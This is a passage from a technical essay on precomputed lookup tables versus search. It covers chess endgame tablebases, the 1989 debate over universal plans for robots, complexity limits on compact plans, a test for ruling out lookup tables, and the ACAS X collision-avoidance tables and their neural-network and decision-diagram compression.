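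Storing values can cut the cube's table to 0.9 MB. Neighboring states differ in their distance from the solution by at most one, so the table only needs to store the remainder when each distance is divided by three, which takes two bits. A program can then try the nine turns and compare remainders to find which ones lead closer to the solution, but it may have to read ten entries for each turn it makes instead of one.

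The most widely used chess tables today are the Syzygy tables, whose format comes from the programmer Ronald de Man. For each combination of pieces, one file stores outcomes and another stores distances. The set for seven pieces was finished in August 2018. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that this took five months on a machine with 384 processor threads. The files hold 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. They compress this well because neighboring entries are often alike.

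| Pieces, including kings | Legal positions | Size of Syzygy tables |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 26 billion | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 1.5 to 2 PB (estimate) |

Eight-piece tables are incomplete. Marc Bourzutschky generated the largest collection so far, and the free chess server Lichess put it online. According to Lichess' *Op1* (2026), it covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. An eight-piece table usually depends on many others, because pawns can promote to other pieces. Two pawns that face each other cannot promote until a player captures something, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position that already has an entry. The collection takes up 63 tebibytes and contains only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions,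 but it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

In May 2026, De Man released a program that can in principle generate the remaining 8-piece tables on ordinary hardware. He reported its first two tables in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, written under the name syzygy. One of them, for four knights against two rooks, took less than six hours to generate. The full set needs 2,520 tables, and he estimates that the largest ones without pawns would take around two weeks each. He does not expect the set to be complete before the end of 2030, mainly because someone would have to store and distribute up to two petabytes of data.

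Perfect tables add little to a strong search program. *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a discussion on a chess programming forum, includes a test of 50,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, one with access to six-piece tables. The copy without tables won 13,671 games and lost 13,853, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Search apparently provides nearly all of the tables' practical benefit in these endings. The test does not show that Stockfish plays them perfectly without tables, however, because it measured the results of whole games, many of which were probably decided before only six pieces remained.

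### Where the tables stop

A seven-piece table has no entry for a position with eight pieces, not even an approximate one, so the program has to search until captures lead to positions in the table. A neural network trained on chess gives an answer for any number of pieces, though the answer may be bad. Some of the positions missing from a seven-piece table are hard. In 1976, Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi agreed to a draw in an ending that is a win for White, according to the new eight-piece tables. Lichess describes the win as tricky even with a chess program to help.

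Castling causes a different problem. A player may castle only if neither the king nor the rook involved has moved, and the board doesn't show this. Tables assume that castling is impossible, which is nearly always true by the time so few pieces are left but can be false in composed puzzles. In one by Erik Pogosyants, White is meant to win by castling with checkmate on the second move. The table doesn't contain this solution, but it does contain another first move that wins in 33 moves.

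The fifty-move rule matters more in practice. Either player may claim a draw if both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Distance-to-mate tables ignore this rule. With two bishops against a knight, for example, White can need as many as 66 moves to force a capture or mate. A program that follows the table from such a position gets closer to mate with every move, but Black can claim a draw after the fiftieth. The proof that the program will reach mate applies to chess without the rule. Under the rule, the distance also depends on the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, so a complete table would need separate values for different counts. Galen Huntington computed such tables for up to five pieces, and he and Guy Haworth published them in 2015.

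The Syzygy tables save space by storing the distance to the next capture or pawn move that keeps the win, or to mate if that comes first. This distance falls in the same way as the distance to mate. A game can contain only a limited number of captures and pawn moves, so mate must eventually follow. As revoof notes, the resulting play secures the right outcome under the fifty-move rule but does not aim for the fastest mate. A program that follows these distances will capture a rook rather than give a check that forces mate on the next move, even if the capture delays mate by one move.

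Even the Syzygy outcomes assume that the last move was a capture or a pawn move, according to *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, part of the documentation for the python-chess programming library. Suppose the players have already made 40 moves without either, and the next winning capture is 15 moves away. The file lists a win, but the defender can claim a draw once the count reaches 50. Unlike a missing eight-piece entry, this error gives the program no warning, because the table's index does not include the move count and the lookup returns an ordinary value.

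## Universal plans: a stored action for every situation a robot can meet

Chess endings have fixed rules and few pieces, but a robot has to act in a much less orderly world. In the late 1980s, researchers in AI planning argued over whether stored responses could also run a robot. A classical planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. If something unexpected happens halfway through, the rest of the sequence may be useless, and the robot has to plan again. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed the universal plan, which has a goal but no fixed starting state. It gives a reaction for whatever situation the robot finds itself in, and a program can build it from descriptions of what each action does.

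### Building a tower next to a baby

Schoppers's test problem involves a robot arm, a table and some blocks. *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, his later patent, describes the robot's task as building a tower with block A on B and B on C. A baby on the same table knocks towers over, snatches blocks out of the robot's hand and throws them at it. The robot may not touch the baby or snatch blocks back, and it cannot keep anything out of the baby's reach. A fixed sequence of actions is no use because the baby can undo any step.

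A simplified version shows how a universal plan copes. Suppose each action moves one block from the top of a stack to the table or to the top of another stack. Three blocks can then stand in 13 arrangements: six towers of three, six towers of two with one block beside them, and one with all three on the table. A table with 13 entries would cover them all, but so do four rules, of which the robot applies the first that fits:

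1. If A is on B and B is on C, do nothing.
2. If B is on C and the other two blocks, A and C, are on the table, put A on B.
3. If all three blocks are on the table, put B on C.
4. Otherwise, take the top block off the stack and put it on the table.

To correct a wrong tower of three, the robot needs two moves to take it apart and two to rebuild it. Every other arrangement needs fewer moves, and each move reduces the number remaining by one. If the baby knocks the tower over, the blocks land in one of the same 13 arrangements, and the robot continues without replanning. It finishes if the baby leaves it alone for four moves. In Flint's outcome definition, the finished tower is the target and all 13 arrangements are the basin of attraction.

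Schoppers stores his plans as trees. One tree has the goal "A on B" at the top, with the action that achieves it, lowering the arm. The next level lists the conditions for that action: B must be clear, the hand must be holding A, and the hand must be over B. Each condition has a subtree with an action and conditions of its own. The robot senses the situation, follows the tree down through the unmet conditions to an action it can take now, takes it and senses again. If a baby grabs A, "holding A" becomes false, and on the next pass the robot follows the tree to the actions for picking A up. The plan also contains rules about order, such as putting B onto C before putting A onto B, because the gripper can lift only one block at a time.

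The planner does most of the searching in advance and adds the results as rules. In his doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, Schoppers (1989) explains that a robot without a finished plan could usually still find something to do, but only by searching, and its choice might be late or badly wrong. Under the patent, a robot that is short of memory can still regenerate parts of the tree while it runs.

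### Ginsberg's counting argument

Two years after the first paper, Matthew Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such plans would be too large for any interesting task, even if they took no effort to compute. He defined a universal plan as "an arbitrary function from the set of possible situations S" to the set of primitive actions. The robot must be able to carry out each action immediately, so an entry such as "think about it and decide" does not qualify.

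Ginsberg supposes that the robot has $n$ sensors that each report yes or no, and $a$ actuators that it can switch on or off. If every combination of readings can occur, there are $2^n$ situations. The plan assigns one of $2^a$ combinations of actions to each, so the number of different plans is

$$(2^a)^{2^n}.$$

He then counts the electronic circuits that could store a plan. A gate with two inputs has four possible input combinations and gives 0 or 1 for each, which makes 16 types of gate. A circuit with $g$ gates has $2g+a$ places where a wire ends, two at each gate and one at each actuator, and each wire can start at any of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors. There are therefore at most

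$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

circuits of that size. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size.

A robot with 20 sensors and one actuator, which only decides whether to act or stay still, has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible situations and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible plans. There are at most about $2^{1{,}012{,}000}$ circuits with 30,000 gates, so even if each computed a different plan, they would cover fewer than one plan in $2^{36{,}000}$. The two counts become equal at about 31,000 gates, which is a tiny circuit by modern standards, but with 40 sensors they become equal at about 15 billion gates. Ginsberg says this gate count grows on the order of $2^n$ for $n$ sensors. His formulas give something closer to $2^n/2n$, which is still exponential.

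Ginsberg uses a single actuator in the example to show that accepting slightly wrong actions, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, doesn't in general solve the problem of the plan's size. Just deciding whether to act already takes an exponential number of gates.

The proof covers nearly all plans, but the plan a robot needs could still be one of the rare small ones. Ginsberg's examples suggest that it usually is not. One is stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The nine blocks can form $9!$, or 362,880, different single towers, and 4,596,553 arrangements if they may stand in several stacks. Another example is chess, where a person planning an attack can ignore the opponent's silly replies but a universal plan has to cover them all. Endgame tables cover every reply, but only for positions with few pieces left.

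In his third example, the baby moves the first block every time the robot goes to get the second. The robot would put the second block down, fetch the first, and repeat the cycle. A person would soon try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. A plan that responds only to where the blocks are now cannot take into account that the baby has already done the same thing five times. The plan could include a count of the baby's interruptions in the situation, but each such addition multiplies the number of situations.

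Ginsberg's conclusion is more moderate than his subtitle, "An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea". He accepts that it may be practical to prepare for all reasonably likely situations, or "even for all the vaguely likely ones". When something else happens, the robot must either make a new plan or make do with whatever its designers provided. He considers making do acceptable for walking or playing a video game. For other tasks he wants a system that can do better by thinking longer, which a direct optimizer can do and a purely amortized one cannot. He suggests that this ability separates cognitive from noncognitive behavior.

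### Chapman: real tasks are not arbitrary functions

In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), David Chapman objects that the counting argument would also rule out tasks that are feasible. Because it doesn't depend on anything specific to sensors or actions, it could be applied to pixels to show that vision is impossible, or to records to show the same of business data processing. Those tasks are feasible because their inputs have structure. Many possible inputs never occur, and a program can sort the rest into a modest number of categories. Chapman sees every reason to expect similar structure in the relation between perception and action. He points out that Ginsberg himself relies on a predictable environment to explain why planning can work.

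Chapman's other reply concerns memory. Pengi, a program he wrote with Phil Agre, keeps some information from one moment to the next, so unlike a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense, it can act differently on identical sensor readings. Chapman cites a result by John Tsotsos that vision without memory, and without limits on the possible inputs, would need a number of circuit elements that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. With a small amount of memory, the number grows linearly.

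Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that solves the fruitcake problem and is unrelated to Ned Block's conversation table. It copies any stack of lettered blocks using a few visual markers, which are pointers to places in the scene. The program first moves one marker to the bottom block of the original stack, reads the letter there, and puts a second marker on another block with the same letter. It moves a third marker to the top of the pile on that block. It moves the top block to the table, repeats this until the matching block is clear, and adds the matching block to the copy. The first marker then moves up one block, and the cycle repeats. The copy is complete when the first marker reaches empty space.

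The circuit that controls Chapman's program has 152 gates. His demonstration uses 45 blocks, which have $45!$, or about $10^{56}$, possible configurations, and he reports that the program acts correctly in every one. By Ginsberg's count, an arbitrary plan for so many situations would need more than $10^{53}$ gates. Chapman says his circuit can be so much smaller because most of the information in the scene is irrelevant. For example, a robot that has to dig out a block does not need to know which blocks are on top of it, since it moves them all to the table.

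The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which can find a block with a given letter in one operation. Ginsberg had criticized an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson for leaving most of the problem to its sensors, which reported how much of "fruitcake" was already standing and which block to move next. Chapman's markers are less open to this objection because they are general tools that would serve for many tasks. He cites evidence that human vision has similar ones, though for colors and not for letters. Still, he simplified the task by letting the visual system read the simulated blocks directly instead of interpreting an image. He also does not report a test in which something else moved the blocks, and a baby that moved blocks could easily leave the markers pointing at the wrong places.

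Chapman's program also differs from a stored plan because it has no entry for any particular arrangement. One short procedure handles all $10^{56}$ arrangements, much as Levesque's pamphlet handles sums. Chapman shows that a robot can act without planning or an enormous table, which is a different claim from the one Schoppers had to defend. He concedes that Pengi is limited to its own domain, does not improve with practice and is "blind in the face of certain sorts of novel situations".

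### Schoppers: plans as caches

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) presents Schoppers's plans as caches. They store reactions for classes of situations, which takes more memory but lets the robot respond faster on average. Schoppers thinks storing everything and storing nothing are both undesirable, but he defends using more memory than Ginsberg would.

In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguishes pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from caching plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. His counting argument applies to pure reactive plans. He had already raised a practical doubt about caching plans, which was that in an arbitrary situation, deciding what to do when no stored plan fits probably takes the most computation, and a better cache does not help with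 that.

In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) later answered the counting argument directly, objecting that it assumes independent sensors, which most domains don't have. For example, nine blocks with one sensor for each ordered pair, reporting whether the first block is on the second, require 72 sensors and give about $4.7\times10^{21}$ combinations of readings. Nearly all of these are impossible, for instance because they place A on B and B on A, and only 4,596,553 describe real arrangements. Schoppers therefore estimates plan size from the number of possible world states, $w$, and finds that an average plan grows as $w/\log w$.

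This correction alone would not make universal plans practical, because $w$ itself grows very fast. Schoppers uses the approximation $w\approx N^N$ for $N$ blocks, yet his plans grow only as $N^3$. For nine blocks, $N^N$ is about 387 million and $N^3$ is 729. He attributes the difference to variables, which let a single rule such as "to clear a block, remove whatever is on it" replace a separate rule for every pair of blocks. Variables help only where the same rule is right for many objects, so the result supports Chapman's point about structure more than it supports tables in general.

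### A limit on plans that are both small and fast

Neither side had proved much about the kinds of planning problem that robots might face. Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström published a proof in 1996, and Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström revised it in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000). They describe a world by a list of yes-or-no facts and a list of actions, each with preconditions and effects. They require only that a universal plan never specify an impossible action and that it eventually reach the goal, by any route, if the goal is reachable. They call the second property acceptance-completeness.

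Their theorem shows that plans whose size, working memory and computing time per action are all polynomial cannot exist for all planning problems unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Polynomial here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem description. The hierarchy is a series of classes of problems built on top of P and NP, each containing the one before, and a collapse would mean that all the classes above some level are the same. Most complexity theorists believe the hierarchy does not collapse, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

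The proof turns 3SAT, a hard logical puzzle, into a planning problem. A 3SAT puzzle has $n$ variables and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_4$ is false or $x_7$ is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Jonsson and colleagues build one planning world for each $n$. Each action either sets a variable permanently to true or false, or ticks off a clause that the chosen values satisfy. The goal is to tick every possible clause, of which there are at most $8n^3$. Only the starting state depends on the particular puzzle, with all clauses that are not in the puzzle already ticked.

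A single universal plan for this goal would therefore have to handle every puzzle in $n$ variables. Each fact can become true only once, so the plan would finish within $8n^3+2n$ actions, and it would reach the goal exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A small, fast plan for each $n$ would be a short stored aid that makes all puzzles of that size easy to solve. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already shown that if such aids existed for every $n$, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

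Jonsson and colleagues show that small, fast plans cannot always find a solution, even in these worlds, where the shortest solutions all have polynomial length. Bart Selman had previously shown that such plans cannot always find the shortest solution. More work in preparing the plan would not remove the difficulty, because the Karp–Lipton result applies even to stored advice that no computer could produce.

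A universal plan can give the right action in every state if either its size or its running time is unlimited. If size is unlimited, the plan can be a lookup table in the form of a decision tree, which stores an action for every state and returns it after checking each fact once. A planner of fixed size can instead search at every step if it has unlimited time. It works out a shortest solution from the current state, takes the first step, discards the rest and begins again.

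The planner has to find a *shortest* solution, because otherwise the robot may never reach its goal, a problem similar to the one with zero-length roads in the route-planning example. Suppose a robot only needs to press a button, but there is a light switch nearby. When the light is on, its planner proposes "switch it off, then press", and when the light is off, "switch it on, then press". Either plan would work if the robot carried it out in full. But if the robot takes only the first step and then plans again, it flips the switch forever and never presses the button.

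The theorem also doesn't rule out small, fast universal plans for many particular tasks. If a program can find shortest solutions to a task in polynomial time, that program is itself such a plan. Jonsson and colleagues also prove that if every action can be undone, a robot that acts at random will reach any reachable goal with as high a probability as one likes, given enough time. Its program is tiny and stores no answers, but the time can be very long. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states, and for that many states their general bound for a 90% chance of success is over five billion steps.

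*Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, by Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, describes a reactive plan as a compressed set of plans, one for each state from which the goal can be reached. Anything that compresses well has some regularity, so a small reactive plan that works from a huge number of states must use a regularity in the task.

### How many right answers rule out a table

This suggests a test for a system whose inner workings are unknown. If it gives more correct answers than a table of its size could hold, it isn't a table. Alfred Harwood (2025) does the calculations in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. The test bears on the question, described in LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, of whether systems that behave like agents must also have the internal structure of agents, which usually includes some search procedure.

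He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and output and searches the list for the input it receives. With $N$ pairs, the table has $2N$ cells. To save space, the program may replace the entries with short codewords, provided that it can still tell where one ends and the next begins. If the codeword for entry $i$ has $l_i$ bits, this requires

$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i}\le 1,$$

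so short codewords are a limited resource, and the most frequent entries should get them. If entry $i$ fills $m_i$ cells, its best length is $\log_2(2N/m_i)$, and the table takes at least

$$\sum_i m_i\log_2\frac{2N}{m_i}$$

bits. When all inputs and outputs are different, every $m_i$ is 1, and the minimum is $2N\log_2(2N)$.

Harwood's example is a 10,000-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. A table of this kind needs at least about 9,989 bits to store 501 pairs and about 10,011 to store 502, so the program cannot be such a table if it gives 502 correct answers. The length of the strings doesn't matter, because a codeword only has to distinguish an entry from the others. The real minimum is higher, since the program also needs instructions for coding, decoding and looking things up.

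The bound depends heavily on the requirement to store the inputs. Many real tables leave them out and identify each input by the position of its entry. The table for the 2×2×2 Rubik's cube does this and holds its 3,674,160 entries in about 14.7 million bits, while Harwood's formula would require at least 87 million. By his test it would not be a lookup table, although it stores one response per state.

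A commenter on the post raised a related problem, that a program might shorten or scramble the input before using it as an index, and suggested counting distinct outputs instead. Harwood agreed that the number of distinct outputs limits any attempt to rule out tables anywhere in a program. This limit is severe for a policy. The cube table contains only ten different entries, and a robot with ten possible actions would be no easier to test.

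Other comments concerned programs that mix tables with computation, as most real software does. To square the last digit of a number, a program could compute the digit and look up its square in a list of ten. Harwood does not count this as a lookup table, because the first step captures something general about the task and the program works for numbers of any length. Separately, a commenter doubted that the difference between a table and a calculation matters when both give the same answers. Harwood replied that if there are more possible inputs than a finite table has room for, the table must fail on some of them, even if it matches the real function on every input anyone has tried. The commenter still thought that knowing which algorithm a program uses matters much more for predicting its behavior than knowing whether it is a table, and Harwood did not dispute this.

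Harwood notes that a system could pass the test while computing a different function that gives the same outputs on the tested inputs. The system also doesn't need to search. Chapman's block-stacker, for example, never compares one course of action with another.

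## ACAS X: avoiding mid-air collisions with a precomputed table

To prevent mid-air collisions, engineers worked out a response to nearly every situation in advance. Large passenger and cargo aircraft around the world carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and, as a last resort, advises the pilot to climb or descend. TCAS follows rules that people wrote. Its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), takes its advice from a table that a computer fills in on the ground.

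*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the older system, TCAS, chooses its advice. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and estimates when they will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both the time and the distance are small, it simulates a climb and a descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then compares several rates of climb or descent and picks the gentlest one that gives enough separation. TCAS therefore performs a small internal search in flight.

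Engineers had adjusted these rules for decades. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, wrote that nobody could still justify some of them, and that an attempt to fix one part had caused unexpected problems in others. They proposed that engineers model how aircraft, sensors and pilots behave, decide how bad each outcome is, and let a computer derive the best advice. They also foresaw difficulty with certification, because an engineer might not be able to understand the resulting logic by reading it. Regulators would therefore need confidence in the method that produced it.

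### Working backward from a possible collision

The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state under each action, and the costs assigned to states and actions. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so one table entry per state is enough. In ACAS X, a state includes the relative position and the velocities of the two aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories and "no alert". A near collision has a very large cost, while an advisory has a small cost that increases if it reverses an earlier advisory or requires a faster climb or descent.

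The aim is to make the expected total cost as low as possible. Let $c(s,a)$ be the immediate cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that the next state is $s'$. Then

$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\min_a Q(s,a).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ now and the best actions afterward, and $V(s)$ is the expected cost when the first action is also the best one. Dynamic programming computes these numbers backward from the last moment, much as a chess program works backward from checkmate, but it averages over chance events instead of using the opponent's best reply.

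A small example shows one backward step. Suppose height is divided into levels, and the two aircraft collide if they are on the same level when no time steps remain. A collision carries a penalty of 100, and each step under an advisory adds a penalty of 1. In a step without an alert, the pilot's aircraft stays on its level relative to the other aircraft with probability 0.5, and drifts up or down one level with probability 0.25 each. After a "climb" advisory, it rises one level with probability 0.8, two levels with probability 0.1 and none with probability 0.1. A "descend" advisory has the same probabilities for moving down.

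With one step left and the pilot's aircraft one level above the other, the expected costs are:

- no alert: $0.25\times100=25$
- climb: $1+0=1$
- descend: $1+0.8\times100=81$

Climbing is best, so this state has the value 1. If the aircraft are on the same level, doing nothing costs 50, while climbing or descending costs $1+0.1\times100=11$. The program then moves one step further back and uses these results. With two steps left and both aircraft on the same level, climbing costs

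$$1+0.1\times11+0.8\times1+0.1\times0=2.9,$$

and waiting costs $0.5\times11+0.5\times1=6$. The program never has to follow a path all the way to the collision. Continuing in this way gives the following actions and costs, with mirror-image entries for an aircraft below the other.

| Steps left | Same level | One level above | Two levels above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | climb or descend, 11 | climb, 1 | no alert, 0 |
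| 2 | climb or descend, 2.9 | climb, 1.1 | no alert, 0.25 |
| 3 | no alert, 2.0 | climb, 1.31 | no alert, 0.4 |

When the two aircraft are at the same level with three steps left, the best action is to wait, because there is still time to see whether they drift apart by themselves. An aircraft one level higher than the other should already climb. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified version of ACAS X, where it surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no such delay.

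The real calculation for climbing and descending involves up to 10 million states. It takes about 10 minutes on a single thread of a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 MB. There are more possible trajectories than particles in the universe, so a table indexed by whole histories, like Block's table of conversations, would be too large to build. Dynamic programming avoids listing trajectories because all trajectories that pass through the same state share the same future penalties.

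### Using the table in flight

Once a second, ACAS X takes new sensor measurements and estimates the current state. Since the measurements are imprecise, the estimate consists of several possible states $s_i$ with weights $b_i$. The system looks up the costs for each of them and selects the action with the lowest weighted average:

$$a^\star=\arg\min_a\sum_i b_i\,Q(s_i,a).$$

This is why the table stores a cost for every action, not just the best one. In the small example, suppose one step is left and the pilot's aircraft is equally likely to be one level above the other or one level below. Climbing costs 1 in the first case and 81 in the second, and descending costs 81 and 1, so each averages 41. Doing nothing costs 25 in both cases, so it is the best choice even though it is not the best action in either state. A table of best actions would list "climb" for the first state and "descend"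 for the second, with no way to decide between them.

The stored costs are calculated as if the system would know the exact state from the next second onward. This simplifies the calculation but leaves out the benefit of any action that would help the system find out where the other aircraft is.

Choosing the lowest stored cost is a one-step comparison, like a chess program's choice among positions with stored distances. Unlike chess positions, the states of real aircraft rarely match a table entry exactly. The version for climbing and descending blends the costs of the surrounding entries, while the drone version, according to published accounts, uses the nearest one.

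### Simulated safety and use in service

To compare the two systems, Kochenderfer and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters and generated many others from statistical models of US airspace. TCAS reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision to 9.0% of what it would have been without any such system, and ACAS X reduced it to 4.8%. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts. Much of that reduction came from encounters in which two aircraft deliberately pass 500 feet apart vertically, where alerts fell from 42,079 to 18,598. However, the team had adjusted ACAS X over six rounds of such tests, so these figures may somewhat overstate its performance.

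MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) reports that ACAS X reduces collision risk by 59% compared with TCAS and reduces unnecessary disruptive alerts by 25%. The laboratory, which developed much of the system, also reports a successful 2013 flight test program with more than 120 encounter scenarios.

It is less clear whether any airline uses ACAS X yet. According to Aerospace America, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, runs on the same components as TCAS, so switching would be a software upgrade. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had an equipment standard for ACAS Xa since 2020, but Maggard (2023) reported for the agency in *Collision Avoidance Systems* that nobody had yet applied for certification. In early 2026, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing airliners.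 In June, AIN (2026) reported that Congress was still debating whether to require it.

*Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agreement congressional negotiators announced in November covers receivers that show pilots the broadcast positions of other aircraft. Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* points to the FAA's approval, but approving a standard does not put the equipment into aircraft. According to the official documents, airlines may adopt ACAS X, but the documents do not identify any airline that has.

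### Training neural networks to replace the drone tables

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns, and this needs much larger tables. The state includes the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, both speeds and the time until the two are no longer separated in height. These variables have 41, 39, 39, 12, 12 and 10 possible values, so the number of combinations is

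$$41\times39^2\times12^2\times10=89{,}799{,}840.$$

There are five tables of this size, one for each possible previous advisory: "clear of conflict" (no maneuver is necessary) and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Each takes up 944 MB, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

An earlier version had 120 million states and took up more than 2 GB, even after engineers had thinned out the original by a factor of 180. This was still too much for certified aircraft computers, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to predict the five scores for any state. The network needed only 2.4 MB. In Amos's terms, the training is regression, with the table supplying the solved examples.

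The best and second-best actions often score almost the same, so even a tiny error in the network's predicted scores can change the advice. At first the network agreed with the table in only 72% to 74% of the states that call for a turn. Julian and colleagues then changed the training to penalize errors more heavily if they made the best action look worse or another action look better. Agreement rose to between 90% and 94%, depending on the turn, and the network's advice differed from the table's in only 2.02% of all states in the table.

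In 1.5 million simulated encounters, there were about 12.7 near collisions per 100,000 with the network, compared with 15.5 with the table. A network can do better than the table that trained it because its scores change gradually between the listed states instead of jumping from one entry to the next. But the network took 50 times as long as the table to compute its advice.

To reduce the computing time, Julian and colleagues replaced the large network with 45 small ones, each for one previous advisory and one value or range of the time until loss of vertical separation. They also changed the table to avoid alerts that stop too early and then start again. The first set of small networks had 18.5 near collisions per 100,000 encounters, compared with 14.7 for the revised table. Two improvements to the training lowered the networks' rate to 14.5. In a test of 10 million encounters, the final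 rates would give 1,451 near collisions for the networks and 1,472 for the table, a difference that could well be due to chance. The networks reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often than the table did.

Boniol and colleagues report much weaker agreement between published networks of this kind and the current tables. They tested five of the 45 networks, the first one for each previous advisory. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it calls for a turn. The overall average can still be high if most states need no action. For example, if nine tenths need none, 98% agreement there and 60% elsewhere average to 94%.

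These numbers do not measure how well a network can copy its own table. The networks came from earlier work on a smaller table, and they divide the time variable into nine values, while the current tables use ten. Boniol and colleagues compared answers on states extracted from each full table, but do not explain whether they used each network only for the time value it was trained for. If they did not, some of the disagreement comes from using networks on states meant for other networks. In the comparison, choosing a weak left turn instead of a strong one also counts as just as wrong as turning right.

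### Compressing the tables without changing any advice

Boniol and colleagues use binary decision diagrams to shrink the tables without losing any information. Such a diagram leads to an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and different routes can share the same later questions. For the rule "$x$ and $y$ are true, or $y$ and $z$ are true", a full tree of questions has seven branching points. A diagram that starts with $y$ needs only three, because the answer is "no" whenever $y$ is false, and otherwise it depends on $x$ and, only if $x$ is false, on $z$. With the order $x$, $y$, $z$, the diagram needs four.

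For ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues write each state as 30 bits, in a code where neighboring values of a variable differ by a single bit. A program then searches for a good order in which to check the bits. For the table used after a strong right turn, reordering cut the diagram from 902,180 points to 483,638. The five finished diagrams compile to programs of 1.8 to 2.8 MB each and give exactly the same advisory as the tables in every listed state. They are this small because nearby situations usually need the same advice, which is the kind of structure Chapman expected to find in real tasks.

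Comparing the diagrams with 944 MB exaggerates the compression, because they store only the best advisory, not the costs. A plain list of advisories would need three bits per state, or about 34 MB per table, so the diagrams are about 12 to 19 times smaller. Without costs, they cannot combine the advice for several intruders, as Boniol and colleagues acknowledge. They also cannot average over several possible states, as ACAS X does to allow for imprecise sensors.

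An exact copy also preserves any flaws in the table. Other researchers had formulated ten properties that the system should have and tested them on some of the networks. Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten fail in at least one of the tables, and they give a specific state as a counterexample for each failure. The four include some properties that the earlier researchers had proved for networks. The tables minimize expected cost under a model, which does not guarantee that they follow rules people find sensible. When a table breaks such a rule, it is therefore an open question whether engineers should correct the table or the rule.

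### What a wrong entry costs

ACAS X looks up its advice again every second, so a wrong entry need not lead to a collision. If only one entry is wrong and the system chooses the best actions afterward, the error adds an expected cost of

$$Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

In the small example, suppose the pilot's aircraft is one level above the other and a wrong entry gives "descend" instead of "climb". This error adds 80 to the expected cost with one step left, 8.9 with two, and only about 2.2 with three, because there is more time for later entries to correct the course. Other errors hardly matter at any time. For example, climbing with three steps left, when the aircraft are on the same level and the pilot should wait, adds only about 0.2.

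This helps explain why Julian and colleagues found a small difference in simulated safety even though the networks sometimes gave different advice from the table. The percentage of wrong entries is a poor measure of danger unless one also knows how serious the errors are and how often aircraft reach the states where they occur.

But later entries can help only if they are right. Boniol and colleagues note that network errors tend to occur in particular regions of the state space. An aircraft may stay in such a region for several seconds and receive bad advice each time, so errors can build up. They also cite a 2022 analysis in which Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran judged an early network prototype of ACAS Xu unsafe. Corrections also have drawbacks, since the pilot needs time to respond and may lose trust in a system that first advises a climb and then a descent.

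Mathematical proofs of safety also account for later corrections. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, explain that directly checking the main table for climbing and descending is infeasible because it would involve at least half a trillion cases. Researchers instead prove that certain regions are safe, meaning no near collision can happen there if the pilot follows the advisory. An advisory may be acceptable even if following it forever would be unsafe, provided a later one can still prevent a near collision. Cleaveland and colleagues call such an advisory "safeable".

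### Pilots and intruders outside the model

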